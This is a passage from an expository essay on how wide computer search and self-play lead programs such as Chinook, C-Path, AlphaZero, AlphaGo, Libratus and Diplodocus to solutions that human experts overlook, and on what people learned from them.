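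Image generators make the question more pressing, because they can give a designer new examples within seconds. A generated picture may contain something the designer would never have thought of, but the designer has to describe what to generate, and somebody who has just seen an example may simply describe it. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants saw an example design and then sketched their own ideas with an image generator, with Google Image Search or with no help. The experimenters measured how many of the example's 14 main features reappeared in each sketch, how many sketches each person made, how many types these included, and how rarely other participants had produced the same type. A study needs all four measures, because a tool could help people draw more sketches that are all variations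 on the example.

### What conventions store

These experiments make experience look worse than it is, because the researchers chose problems in which the familiar answer was wrong. Chess players learn the smothered mate because it wins games. In the earlier example, one in twenty of all 10,000 designs was good enough, so a designer needed about 20 tests to find one. If three in ten familiar designs are good enough, a designer who starts with those needs about three tests.

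People's rules of thumb can also beat an algorithm for a while. *Learning an Optimization Algorithm through Human Design Iterations* (Sexton and Ren, 2018) describes an online game in which players chose a car's gear ratio and when to accelerate and brake, trying to finish a track on as little energy as possible. It drew more than 2,000 plays from 124 people in its first month. Quite a few players improved faster at first than the computer did on average, but they quit before getting close to the theoretical optimum, and very few beat the computer's best solution. Sexton and Ren then tuned the algorithm to imitate an effective human search, and it performed better. The players were members of the public, so the result is little evidence about trained engineers, but it suggests that human search habits contain information that a general-purpose algorithm lacks.

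Conventions can contain information that the people who follow them don't have. Crilly and Cardoso point out that a product may reflect many years of refinement, and that the people redesigning it may not fully know which features make it work well, or why. This is especially true in crafts, where much of the knowledge of how to shape an object exists only in earlier examples.

A part that looks too thick for its load may include a safety margin for a load that occurs once in ten years. A row of bolts may look clumsier than glue, but it lets a mechanic reach and replace what is behind it. An engineer who repeats these features out of habit gets the benefit without knowing the reason. An engineer or a program that drops them will get a lighter part, but the reason for them may become clear only after the part is in use.

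Change can also be expensive. Crilly and Cardoso note that in aerospace, healthcare and pharmaceuticals, a new design may require new tooling, more testing and new certification. A slightly better design may not justify the expense, so a profession can keep to a convention even when its members know of something better.

A narrow search can still produce original ideas. Crilly and Cardoso describe how a designer can reach unusual ideas through what they call persistence, which means working systematically through one small region of possible designs and discarding the obvious ideas first. In its early stages, this might be mistaken for fixation.

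A convention may survive because it is good, because changing it is impractical, or because nobody has thought of anything else. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and practitioners may not know either.

### Shared training and shared expectations

In a 1990 experiment, the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma showed that recent practice affects which solutions chess players notice. Twelve players solved four problems by smothered mate, then got a position that could be solved the same way but also had two shorter solutions. Ten of them missed both. Half the players then practised problems that used one of the shorter solutions, and half practised problems that used the second. When they saw the position again, each group found the solution it had practised and overlooked the other.

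Members of a profession spend years studying much the same textbooks and admired examples, and their teachers correct the same departures from good practice. Young chess players, for example, learn the smothered mate, and all 34 strong players in Bilalić and colleagues' study noticed it before anything else.

Shared training therefore leads experts to consider options in largely the same order. This explains why people who work independently arrive at similar solutions, which satisficing alone could not explain. It also explains how a whole profession can expect the same kind of solution. Each member thinks of the same few options first, finds one that works, and sees colleagues reach the same result. Much of their agreement may come from what they all learned, even though it looks like independent confirmation.

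Applying the results of small experiments to whole professions is an inference, and it probably holds better for some fields than for others. Professions contain rival schools, and their strongest members may be the least bound by the usual order, as the grandmasters were. But if this inference is right, surprise should depend on training. A solution that surprises everyone in one discipline may look ordinary to people from another, just as the picture that fixated designers from one discipline had no effect on the rest.

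## What a wider search finds

Human experts mostly examine a few familiar options, while a computer can examine millions. The wider search usually finds a better solution, which also tends to differ from the familiar ones and may be new to the field.

### The best of many candidates

Suppose a program generates candidates at random, and their scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected score of the best candidate then depends only on n, the number examined:

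E = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of candidates that score below x. The best score is x when one of the n candidates scores x and the other n − 1 score less.

The integral has no simple solution, but computers can evaluate it. In the table, the values for 10 and 100 come from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and the value for 1,000 comes from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The rest come from *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014).

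| Candidates examined (n) | Expected best score | √(2 ln n) | Chance that the best is among the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | certain |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 5.26 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 6.09 | 6.44 | 1 in 100 million |

The third column gives a common approximation, √(2 ln n). The tail of the bell curve shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2), so about n·e^(−x²/2) candidates score above x, and this number falls to one when x = √(2 ln n). The approximation is too high at every size in the table, and DasGupta and colleagues advise against using it unless n is "fantastically large". It still shows how slowly the best score grows. A tenfold increase from 10 candidates to 100 adds almost one standard deviation, while a thousandfold increase from a million to a billion adds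 only 1.23.

The figures in the last column hold for any distribution of scores, because the best candidate is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence if the candidates come in random order. If a designer examines ten candidates and a program examines the same ten plus 999,990 others, they will choose the same one only once in 100,000 cases.

Only about one candidate in 1.7 million scores as high as 4.86. A designer who examined ten a day would find one about every 470 years, so practitioners have probably never seen anything as good as the program's result. If a thousand designers each examined ten candidates with no overlap, there would be a 1 in 100 chance that one of them examined the program's winner, but if their training led them all to the same ten, their chance would be no better than one designer's.

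How much a wider search improves the best score depends on how the scores are distributed. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best of ten averages 0.91 and the best of 1,000 averages 0.999, so there is soon almost nothing left to gain, although the winning candidate keeps changing. When scores follow the Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are common, a formula from DasGupta and colleagues puts the median best score at about 46 for 100 candidates and about 460,000 for a million. People who run a search seldom know in advance which case they are in.

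A rare solution may also be a familiar design with unusually good dimensions. The calculation therefore explains why nobody has seen the winning design before, but not why it would be unconventional.

### Looking further ahead

A program can also search more widely by following each candidate's consequences further, as checkers programs do. In 1992 Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, played a match for the world title against Marion Tinsley, who had lost only five games since 1950. *Man Versus Machine*, by the project's leader, Schaeffer, recounts the match. Chinook typically examined all sequences of about 20 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and followed some lines for 40 or more.

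Searching further ahead can change which move a program rates best. In the first game, Chinook initially rated a position as even, but a search 17 moves deep showed that Tinsley had a big advantage. In the fifth game, Chinook had two moves that both appeared to draw, chose one and lost. With a few more minutes of search, it would have rejected that move and chosen the other, which does draw.

Some of Chinook's moves surprised strong players. In the second game, it played a new opening move that experts in the audience called "ugly", and one well-known player thought the move had already lost the game. Tinsley disagreed, and said afterwards that later in the game he had only one move that avoided defeat. The game ended in a draw. Chinook won the eighth game, and The Spectator (1992) called one of its moves in that game "a devastating surprise".

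A player who calls a move ugly relies on how such moves usually turn out. A deep search instead checks what follows this particular move, so it can find the exceptions. Some of the credit for the second game belongs to Chinook's team, which had looked for new opening moves before the match.

### Measuring more features

A search can also cover more features of the data, as in C-Path, the breast cancer program that Scherer cites as an example of an unexpected result.

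Pathologists grade breast cancer by examining a stained slice of the tumour under a microscope. Since the 1920s, they have based the grade on three features of the epithelial cells, from which the cancer grows: how far the cells still form tubes, how abnormal their nuclei look and how many are dividing. The supportive tissue around these cells, called the stroma, does not affect the grade. Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, measured both tissues in detail and looked for any features that predicted survival.

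C-Path divided each image into small patches of similar appearance and located the cell nuclei. The researchers labelled patches in 158 images by hand as epithelium or stroma, and the program learned from these labels to classify other patches with 89% accuracy. It then measured 6,642 features per image, including sizes, shapes, textures and brightness, as well as relations such as the average distance from an epithelial nucleus to a stromal one.

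Beck and colleagues used these features to predict which of 248 patients from the Netherlands would be alive five years after surgery. With so many features and so few patients, an unrestricted formula could fit the data perfectly by chance, so they used L1-regularised logistic regression, which penalises the weight on each feature and leaves most weights at zero.

To test the formula, they split the Dutch patients into eight groups and predicted survival in each using a formula fitted to the other seven. Patients rated as high-risk died sooner (P < 0.001). They then applied the formula to 286 patients from Vancouver, who included more older women and more advanced cancers. The 63 patients rated as high-risk also died sooner than the other 223 (P = 0.001). In both cohorts, the prediction added information beyond age, tumour size, grade and other standard measures.

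Beck and colleagues repeatedly resampled the Dutch patients and identified 11 features that reliably contributed to the prediction, eight describing the epithelium and three the stroma. Among the Vancouver patients, a formula with only the stromal features separated patients by survival at P = 0.004, and one with only the epithelial features did so at P = 0.02. The stromal feature with the most weight measured roughly whether the stroma formed large continuous areas, as in a healthy breast, or had thin cords of cancer cells running through it. Patients with large continuous areas of stroma lived longer.

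Beck and colleagues concluded that the stroma predicted survival better than the epithelium. The two P-values are weak evidence for that ranking, because a smaller P-value doesn't by itself mean that a formula predicts better. There is stronger evidence that the stroma contains useful information.

Daphne Koller, the computer scientist who led the project, said in Scientific American's *Computerized Pathologist Grades Breast Tumors and Predicts Outcomes* that pathologists "don't look at the stroma at all". That was true of grading, but researchers had been interested in the stroma for years. Four of the people behind C-Path had worked on *Determination of Stromal Signatures in Breast Carcinoma* (West, Nuyten and colleagues, 2005). According to ecancer's *Research team trains computer to evaluate breast cancer*, the result supported what many scientists had already been arguing. The result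 departed from what pathologists did, but cancer researchers already believed it was possible, so Scherer's claim that it contradicted prevailing medical thought seems too strong.

In Health Imaging's *Computer analysis aids in predicting breast cancer patient outcomes*, Koller explained the finding by saying that the computer "strips away that bias" towards features already known to matter. This is partly right, because nobody had limited the list to those features. But people still chose what the program could measure and taught it to tell the two tissues apart. When Beck and colleagues trained the tissue classifier on Dutch images alone, the predictions for Vancouver patients were no longer statistically significant.

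Each sample was also only 0.6 millimetres across. When a Vancouver patient had two images, C-Path assigned both to the same risk group only 69% of the time. For patients with a single image, its predictions were not significantly related to survival.

Later work has supported the finding about the stroma more than it has supported C-Path itself. *Emerging Tools for Computer-Aided Diagnosis and Prognostication*, a 2014 review, noted that nobody had yet explained the molecular basis of the predictive features or shown that such methods worked on whole slides. In *A population-level computational histologic signature for invasive breast cancer prognosis*, Amgad, Hodge and colleagues (2023) developed a new score from a much larger group of patients and tested it on other patients. It predicted survival better than pathologists' grades did, largely because of features of the stroma and immune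 cells.

### Patterns that arise by chance

A wide search also finds patterns that mean nothing. If none of C-Path's 6,642 features were related to survival, about 330 would still pass the usual 5% test for significance. By the best-of-n formula, the highest of 6,642 independent measurements of noise would be about 3.75 standard deviations above the mean. A researcher who had measured only that feature would think the result had a 1 in 11,000 probability of occurring by chance. Many of C-Path's features overlap, which reduces the number of independent chances for a false pattern but doesn't eliminate the problem.

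Real patterns can be weaker than the strongest accidental ones. DasGupta and colleagues simulated 10,000 measurements, of which 60 contained a real signal averaging 3.03 standard deviations and the rest were noise. The largest noise value among 10,000 averages about 3.85. Only about six of the 60 signals exceeded a cut-off of √(2 ln n), or 4.29, where n is the number of measurements. With lower cut-offs, up to 14 were detected, along with about one false signal on average.

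Chemists face the same problem when they search for new drugs. In *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I*, Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020) cite a common estimate of about 10^60 possible small molecules. They warn that screening a large collection by computer can produce thousands of false positives even with a very accurate model. For example, a model that wrongly accepts one inactive molecule in 10,000 will accept about 10,000 inactive molecules from a collection of 100 million.

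The best protection is to test the result on data that the search did not use. C-Path's results in Vancouver are therefore stronger evidence than its fit to the Dutch patients. Beck and colleagues had thousands of features to choose from in the Dutch data but tested only a few formulas in Vancouver, so a good result there was far less likely to come from luck. A noisy evaluator causes a similar problem in a search for designs, because the winning design's score is then partly luck.

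### The limits of brute force

Looking further ahead soon takes any computer too long. At about 30 legal moves per position, chess has roughly 6 × 10^14 sequences of ten moves, five by each player. A machine that checked 60 million of them a second would need nearly four months. One more move by each player would raise that to about 280 years.

Chess programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta pruning, which never changes the score of the best move. Suppose a program has found that White's first option scores +1, and that Black has a reply to the second option that scores −7. The program can drop the second option without examining Black's other replies, because the first is already better for White.

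How much the program saves depends on the order in which it examines moves. If it always looks at the best moves first, it needs to check only about 49 million of the 6 × 10^14 sequences, which takes less than a second, but it saves almost nothing if it looks at the worst moves first. Being able to guess which moves are good therefore helps a program far more than a somewhat faster computer would.

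Strong chess programs also search promising lines more deeply and cut short those that look bad. The computer scientist Heinz, reviewing the results of the World Computer-Chess Championships, called the common description of these programs as brute-force searchers "grossly wrong". Silver's brute-force explanation of unusual chess moves therefore leaves out this selectivity, which is much of what makes the calculation useful.

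Chinook's developers reached a similar view after Tinsley won the 1992 match by four games to two, with 33 draws. In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) argued that beyond some point additional search is not worth the extra computation, and that checkers programs were close to that point. They described their evidence as anecdotal. In chess, however, some studies had suggested that programs kept improving steadily as they searched deeper.

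Tinsley was evidence that good play doesn't require examining more positions. He could correctly analyse some positions whose solutions were more than 60 moves long, far beyond Chinook's usual depth. In 1980, before Chinook, he wrote that checkers programs might consider a lot of moves, but "they do not see much".

For a rematch in 1994, the team gave Chinook much more knowledge as well as a faster computer that searched at least two moves deeper. They enlarged its database of endings, checked its openings and added a table for recognising a tactical trick that had caused about half of its serious misjudgements. Tinsley withdrew because of ill health after six draws, so the match could not show how much each change had helped.

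Schaeffer and colleagues had also predicted that computers would not dominate chess until researchers dealt with the problems of deep brute-force search. Four years later, Deep Blue beat Kasparov while examining about 100 million times as many positions a second as he did. This was a success for fast search, although the IBM team had also worked on how the program evaluated positions. Even with its advantage in speed, Deep Blue won only two of the six games, lost one and drew three.

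### Fewer positions, better moves

A 1,000-game chess match between two programs tested more directly how much the number of positions examined matters. DeepMind published the results in *Science* in 2018. Its program AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

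AlphaZero could examine fewer positions than Stockfish because its search was more selective. For any position, its neural network estimates who is likely to win and how promising each legal move is. The search begins with the moves that the network rates highly and spends more time on those that turn out well. It also tries some moves that it has explored little. Stockfish at that time scored positions with a formula that people had written and tuned.

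AlphaZero examined fewer positions than Stockfish but did not necessarily do less computing, because it ran on specialised chips and performed far more arithmetic for each position. Its network had also learned from millions of practice games, so much of the searching took place before the match. Still, the result is strong evidence that the number of positions a program examines during a game is a poor guide to how well it plays.

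Since then, the two approaches have become more alike. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to score positions, which made the program slower but considerably stronger, and in 2024 they removed the last of the hand-written scoring. The 2025 and 2026 versions still examine millions of positions a second, but they search unpromising moves less deeply. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, uses a larger network and examines far fewer positions. Stockfish's developers have also used data from Leela to train their own network.

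The choice of where to look can matter even more outside games. Suppose a design consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, each right or wrong regardless of the others, and its score is the number of right ones. A random design scores about 50, the best of ten random designs about 58, and the best of a million about 74. A searcher who starts with any design, tries changing each choice in turn, and keeps only the changes that raise the score will reach 100 after 100 tests.

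That method works because the choices don't affect one another. When choices do interact, changing one at a time can lead to a local optimum, a design that no single change improves even though a very different design would be better. The searcher then has to widen the search again or know something about which combinations are worth trying.

The number of candidates searched does not fully explain unexpected solutions. AlphaZero examined fewer positions than Stockfish, yet grandmasters found its style striking, especially its willingness to give up pieces for an advantage that appeared only many moves later. A wide search can reach solutions that people have never examined, but in a space as large as chess it will rarely find the good ones unless something directs it towards them.

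## Learning by self-play in Go, poker and Diplomacy

AlphaZero learned which chess moves to examine first through self-play, a form of training in which a program plays against copies of itself. It started with the rules of chess but no master games or maxims about good play. Self-play is a good way to test Scherer's claim that machines find strange solutions because they lack human preconceptions, since a program's designers can decide how much human play to include in its training.

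### Play, score, adjust, repeat

The method is easiest to follow in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it works. Like AlphaZero's, its neural network gives each legal move a probability p and estimates who will win as a number v between −1 and +1. The network's weights start out random, so these outputs are meaningless at first.

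Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 lines of play from the current position. At every step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the move's average result so far. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus favours moves that the network rates highly, but it shrinks with every try. Suppose the network gives one move 60% and another 1%, and both have the same Q. After the search has tried the first move 59 times and the second not at all, the two bonuses are equal, because 0.60/(1 + 59) = 0.01/(1 + 0), and the search begins to look at the second.

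The shrinking bonus counters a habit that Bilalić and colleagues saw in chess experts, who kept looking back at the squares related to their first idea. The search keeps giving a favoured move many simulations only if the move's results stay good.

When the simulations are finished, the share that each move received gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than p did. The program picks its move according to π, and its opponent, which is the same program, does likewise. The rules of Go then decide the winner, z, which is +1 or −1. Finally, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

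(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the winner was wrong. The second, summed over the legal moves, is large when the network gave low probabilities to moves that the search gave high probabilities. The last term keeps the weights small to prevent the network from overfitting to particular games. The adjusted network then guides the next round of games.

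Small discoveries can build on each other in this loop. Suppose the 1% move works well and receives 400 of the 1,600 simulations. Training then raises the network's probability for it from 1% towards 25%. In later games the search tries the move early and can use more simulations to explore what follows, where it may find another neglected move. In an interview recounted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, described the process as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of one another.

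The network learns from the search, which usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. But training doesn't require search. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a program from scratch by self-play without search, using seven graphics processors for five months, and it reached about the level of AlphaGo.

### Move 37

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016 began by learning from human games. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DeepMind first trained it to predict experts' moves, using 30 million positions from games between human experts, and then improved it through self-play. During a game, its search used a network trained in this way to concentrate on likely moves.

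AlphaGo could estimate how likely a person was to play any given move. According to a post-match statement reproduced by History of Information, the chance of a human playing move 37, the shoulder hit on the fifth line, was 1 in 10,000. This low estimate counted heavily against the move, but AlphaGo played it because its other calculations favoured it.

Marc Lanctot, who had worked on AlphaGo, told Dharna and colleagues how people in DeepMind's London office reacted to the move. Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the program well, was explaining the match to his colleagues. He stopped when the move appeared and spent some time trying to work out why AlphaGo had chosen it. For the next hour or two, nobody in the room was sure how the game would go, but AlphaGo eventually won.

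Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version, as saying that AlphaGo's decisions are "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play". That description fits AlphaGo Zero better than the 2016 program that played move 37, which had begun by imitating people. The 2016 program differed from a human professional in that it could give up a convention when its calculations favoured something else.

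People can also find unexpected moves. In the fourth game Lee played move 78, which also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to AlphaGo's data, and it led to his only win of the match.

### A program with no human games

AlphaGo Zero trained without any human games. Silver and colleagues report that after three hours of training it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

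AlphaGo Zero's corner play is the best record of how it treated human conventions. Go players learn standard corner sequences, called joseki, which people have refined over many centuries. AlphaGo Zero discovered common joseki on its own. Ten hours into training, it most often played a weak corner sequence. By 47 hours, it most often invaded the corner at the point three lines in from each edge, a move professionals also like. Later it replaced the usual continuation with a previously unknown variation.

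However, AlphaGo Zero learned things in a different order from humans. Beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training, which surprised Silver and colleagues.

Chess programs rediscovered human ideas in the same way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero discovered and frequently played every opening that people had played more than 100,000 times in an online database. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts could be detected in the activity of AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game.

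These rediscoveries are good evidence that much of what experts teach is sound. A program that knew only the rules found many of the same sequences and then improved on some of them. After losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go, which seems too harsh (quoted in Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

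Silver and colleagues also tested what a program gains by copying people. They trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves in a collection of human games. The human-trained network played better at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games. But the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

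The network trained on human games predicted experts' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did but was the weaker player, so at least some of AlphaGo Zero's departures from human play were improvements. However, the experiment compared self-play with pure imitation, so the human-trained network could not correct the mistakes it copied.

AlphaGo Master used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used hand-made board features. It beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games, so learning from human games had not limited it to a human level. It then lost by 89 games to 11 to a larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days. This suggests that human input became a handicap at the highest level of play, though the match can't separate the effect of the human games from that of the features.

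### Libratus and the very large bet

In poker, players can't see each other's cards, and bluffing is part of the game. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals in 2017 at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which players may bet all their chips at any time. A program had lost a similar contest in 2015, and many players had thought machines were still far from a threat.

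The professionals usually bet in proportion to the pot, the money already on the table. In an interview excerpted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown says that a player facing a $100 pot might bet between $25 and $100, or $150 when feeling adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. An opponent with the second-best hand possible might then spend five minutes deciding whether the program had the best hand or was bluffing.

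Some arithmetic shows why such a bet is awkward to face. A player who calls a bet of B into a pot of P risks B to win P + B, so calling breaks even if it wins with probability

B/(P + 2B).

A player who calls a $100 bet into a $100 pot must win one time in three to break even. For a $10,000 bet into the same pot, the player must win just under one time in two, so the bettor can bluff more often. If no betting follows, one bluff for every two strong hands leaves the opponent no better off calling the $100 bet than folding, and almost one bluff for every strong hand does the same for the $10,000 bet. A player who bluffs much more than that will lose money to opponents who call, and opponents will fold to a player who never bluffs.

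Expert poker players knew that they could make huge bets. By Brown's account, they avoided them because the people who made such bets were mostly bad players who went all in for no reason. The huge bet is thus one of Scherer's rejected solutions, which people had thought of and set aside. The experts were right about the players they had watched, but nobody had shown them what the same bet could do when made with the right mixture of hands.

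*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which Brown co-wrote, lists Libratus among the successes of self-play without human data. If that is right, Libratus prepared without any record of what human players expected. Its large bets had to work in self-play, and their effect on people was a consequence. The bets may therefore not support the conclusion Dharna and colleagues draw from the match, that a strong enough program will exploit patterns in human expectations.

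Every evening the professionals received a log of all the hands Libratus had held that day, including those it would normally have kept hidden, but they still lost. Several said afterwards that they would use very large bets more, and Brown reports that such bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. Professionals now routinely train with programs.

### Diplodocus and risky openings

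In chess, Go and two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. This makes self-play reliable, because a strategy that no copy of the program can beat is also safe against people. In Diplomacy, by contrast, seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres, and it's almost impossible to win without cooperating. Players can't talk in the "no-press" version, so they signal their intentions through the orders they give their armies and fleets.

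People use only a few of the many possible conventions for cooperating, and a program that learns alone may settle on others. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to language, where programs that invented their own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English. They entered DORA, a program trained entirely by self-play, in a Diplomacy tournament against people, and its lack of human preconceptions was a handicap. It averaged 13% of the available score, slightly below an equal share of one seventh, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. An expert who reviewed its games said that it attacked too many players at once and did not consider that this would turn them against it.

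Bakhtin and colleagues therefore built Diplodocus, which learned by self-play but with a penalty for straying from human habits. They first trained a model τ to imitate human players. Diplodocus then looked for a strategy π that maximised

expected score − λ · D(π‖τ),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the strategy departs from the imitation. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If Q(a) is the expected score of an action a, the best strategy chooses each action with a probability proportional to τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ).

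Suppose people choose a bold action 1% of the time and a cautious one 99% of the time, and the bold one is worth two percentage points more. A player with λ at 0.1 would choose the bold action about 1.2% of the time. This rises to 7% with λ at 0.01, and to practically always with λ at 0.0001. Diplodocus modelled its opponents with λ values between 0.0001 and 0.1, but used 0.0001 for its own moves, except on the first turn, when it used 0.01. It therefore used human data mainly to predict other players, and human habits put little constraint on its own moves.

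Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop a related program, described several of Diplodocus's games to Dharna and colleagues. People playing Germany traditionally rely on armies, but Diplodocus built mostly fleets early in the game and attacked Scandinavia. Fleets are of little use for defending Germany, so the plan depended on France leaving the weak western border alone. Most French players did, because they didn't see a Germany with mostly fleets as a threat. In another game Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its whole homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later retook the homeland and finished in an extremely strong position.

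Dharna and colleagues attribute such play to training, which rewards the strategy with the highest average result, while people who face a risk often give more weight to the worst that could happen. Suppose one opening always yields 25% of the score, and another yields 60% in half the games and nothing in the rest. The second has the higher average, 30%, but a player who wants to avoid being wiped out may prefer the first. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players, himself included, would improve their average by adopting the German opening. He still won't play all of it: "I hate the idea that I could be throwing away a game".

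The explanation is plausible, but it relies heavily on one expert's recollections. It also depends on every player wanting the highest average score. Another expert, who reviewed games for Bakhtin and colleagues without knowing which program had played them, thought that one version of Diplodocus took too many risks for tournament play, where the scoring is different. A person who plays safe may sensibly be pursuing a different goal. The German opening worked partly because French players misread it, so it could become less effective as they learn.

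In the tournament, 62 people played 200 games, each with one program against six humans. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, ranking first and third among players with at least five games. Each average had a standard error of four percentage points, so, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, the results do not establish that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

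Three experts disagreed about the bolder version after each reviewed a different set of seven games. One called its play exceptional and another very strong, but the third thought it very weak, because it kept abandoning its position for adventures that generally failed. A strategy whose results are good on average but vary widely could easily produce this disagreement, because failures can dominate a sample of only seven games.

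Zijlstra has adopted some of the program's ideas in a milder form. When under attack, he now pushes for areas that are easier to hold, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, instead of prioritising his home centres. This helped him match the program's results for much of one tournament.

### What Go players learned

The best evidence about what people learn from such programs comes from Go, because professionals have recorded their games for so long. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. The researchers graded every move with KataGo, a program far stronger than any person. If KataGo's own choice had a 55% chance of winning and the human move had 52%, the human move scored 97, which is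 100 minus the difference of 3 percentage points.

The average quality of players' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen before in their records. Such moves had been coming later and later as the records grew, but after 2016 they began to come earlier.

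New moves also became better. Before the programs arrived, a new move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which reduced the gap to 0.09, so new moves are still very slightly worse on average. The earlier gap fits the idea that conventions reflect useful experience, since moves that departed from them used to be worse on average.

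The players might have improved by memorising the programs' moves, and Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent to memorise. Replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. Memorisation may explain some of the progress, but players seem to have learned something more general.

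A natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* gives stronger evidence than the timing alone that the programs caused the improvement. Go players serving in the South Korean army had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while comparable players with access did. The same article summarises work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of play began to rise when a free program appeared in early 2017, and that younger players improved considerably more than older ones. One would expect this age difference if long experience makes people slower to change the order in which they consider moves.

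Another possible objection is that the judge, KataGo, was itself a program, and players who study with software will naturally come to choose the moves it would choose. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes how KataGo began with random play and used no human games, so its standards did not come from people. If anything, this strengthens the objection, because the players may have been studying programs that choose similar moves. The best answer is that these programs beat even the best human players, so matching their moves more often is probably an improvement, even if the exact size of the gain depends on the judge.

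People have also adopted particular moves from these programs. Silver says that professionals study the corner sequences AlphaGo Zero preferred, and that these are now normal in top-level play. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares 300 years of human games with the choices of a similar program. Human moves gradually came to match the program's more often, and the agreement rose steeply after such a program became public in 2017. A move that is unexpected because experts don't play it can therefore stop being unexpected within a few years, even though it still works for the same reasons.

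### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Go players mostly had to work out the ideas behind the programs' moves for themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero's chess network and teach them to people.

The researchers represented an idea as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a line it had considered and rated lower. They looked for a direction that involved as few components of the network as possible and along which the preferred line scored higher at every step. This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar.

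Schut and colleagues filtered the candidate ideas for those that were new and could be taught to another program. To test whether an idea could be taught, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the idea. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Only 2.4% of the candidates passed. An idea counted as new if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did. This second filter removed 27% of the remaining candidates.

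Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, then solved puzzles based on the surviving ideas. Afterwards they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
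|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

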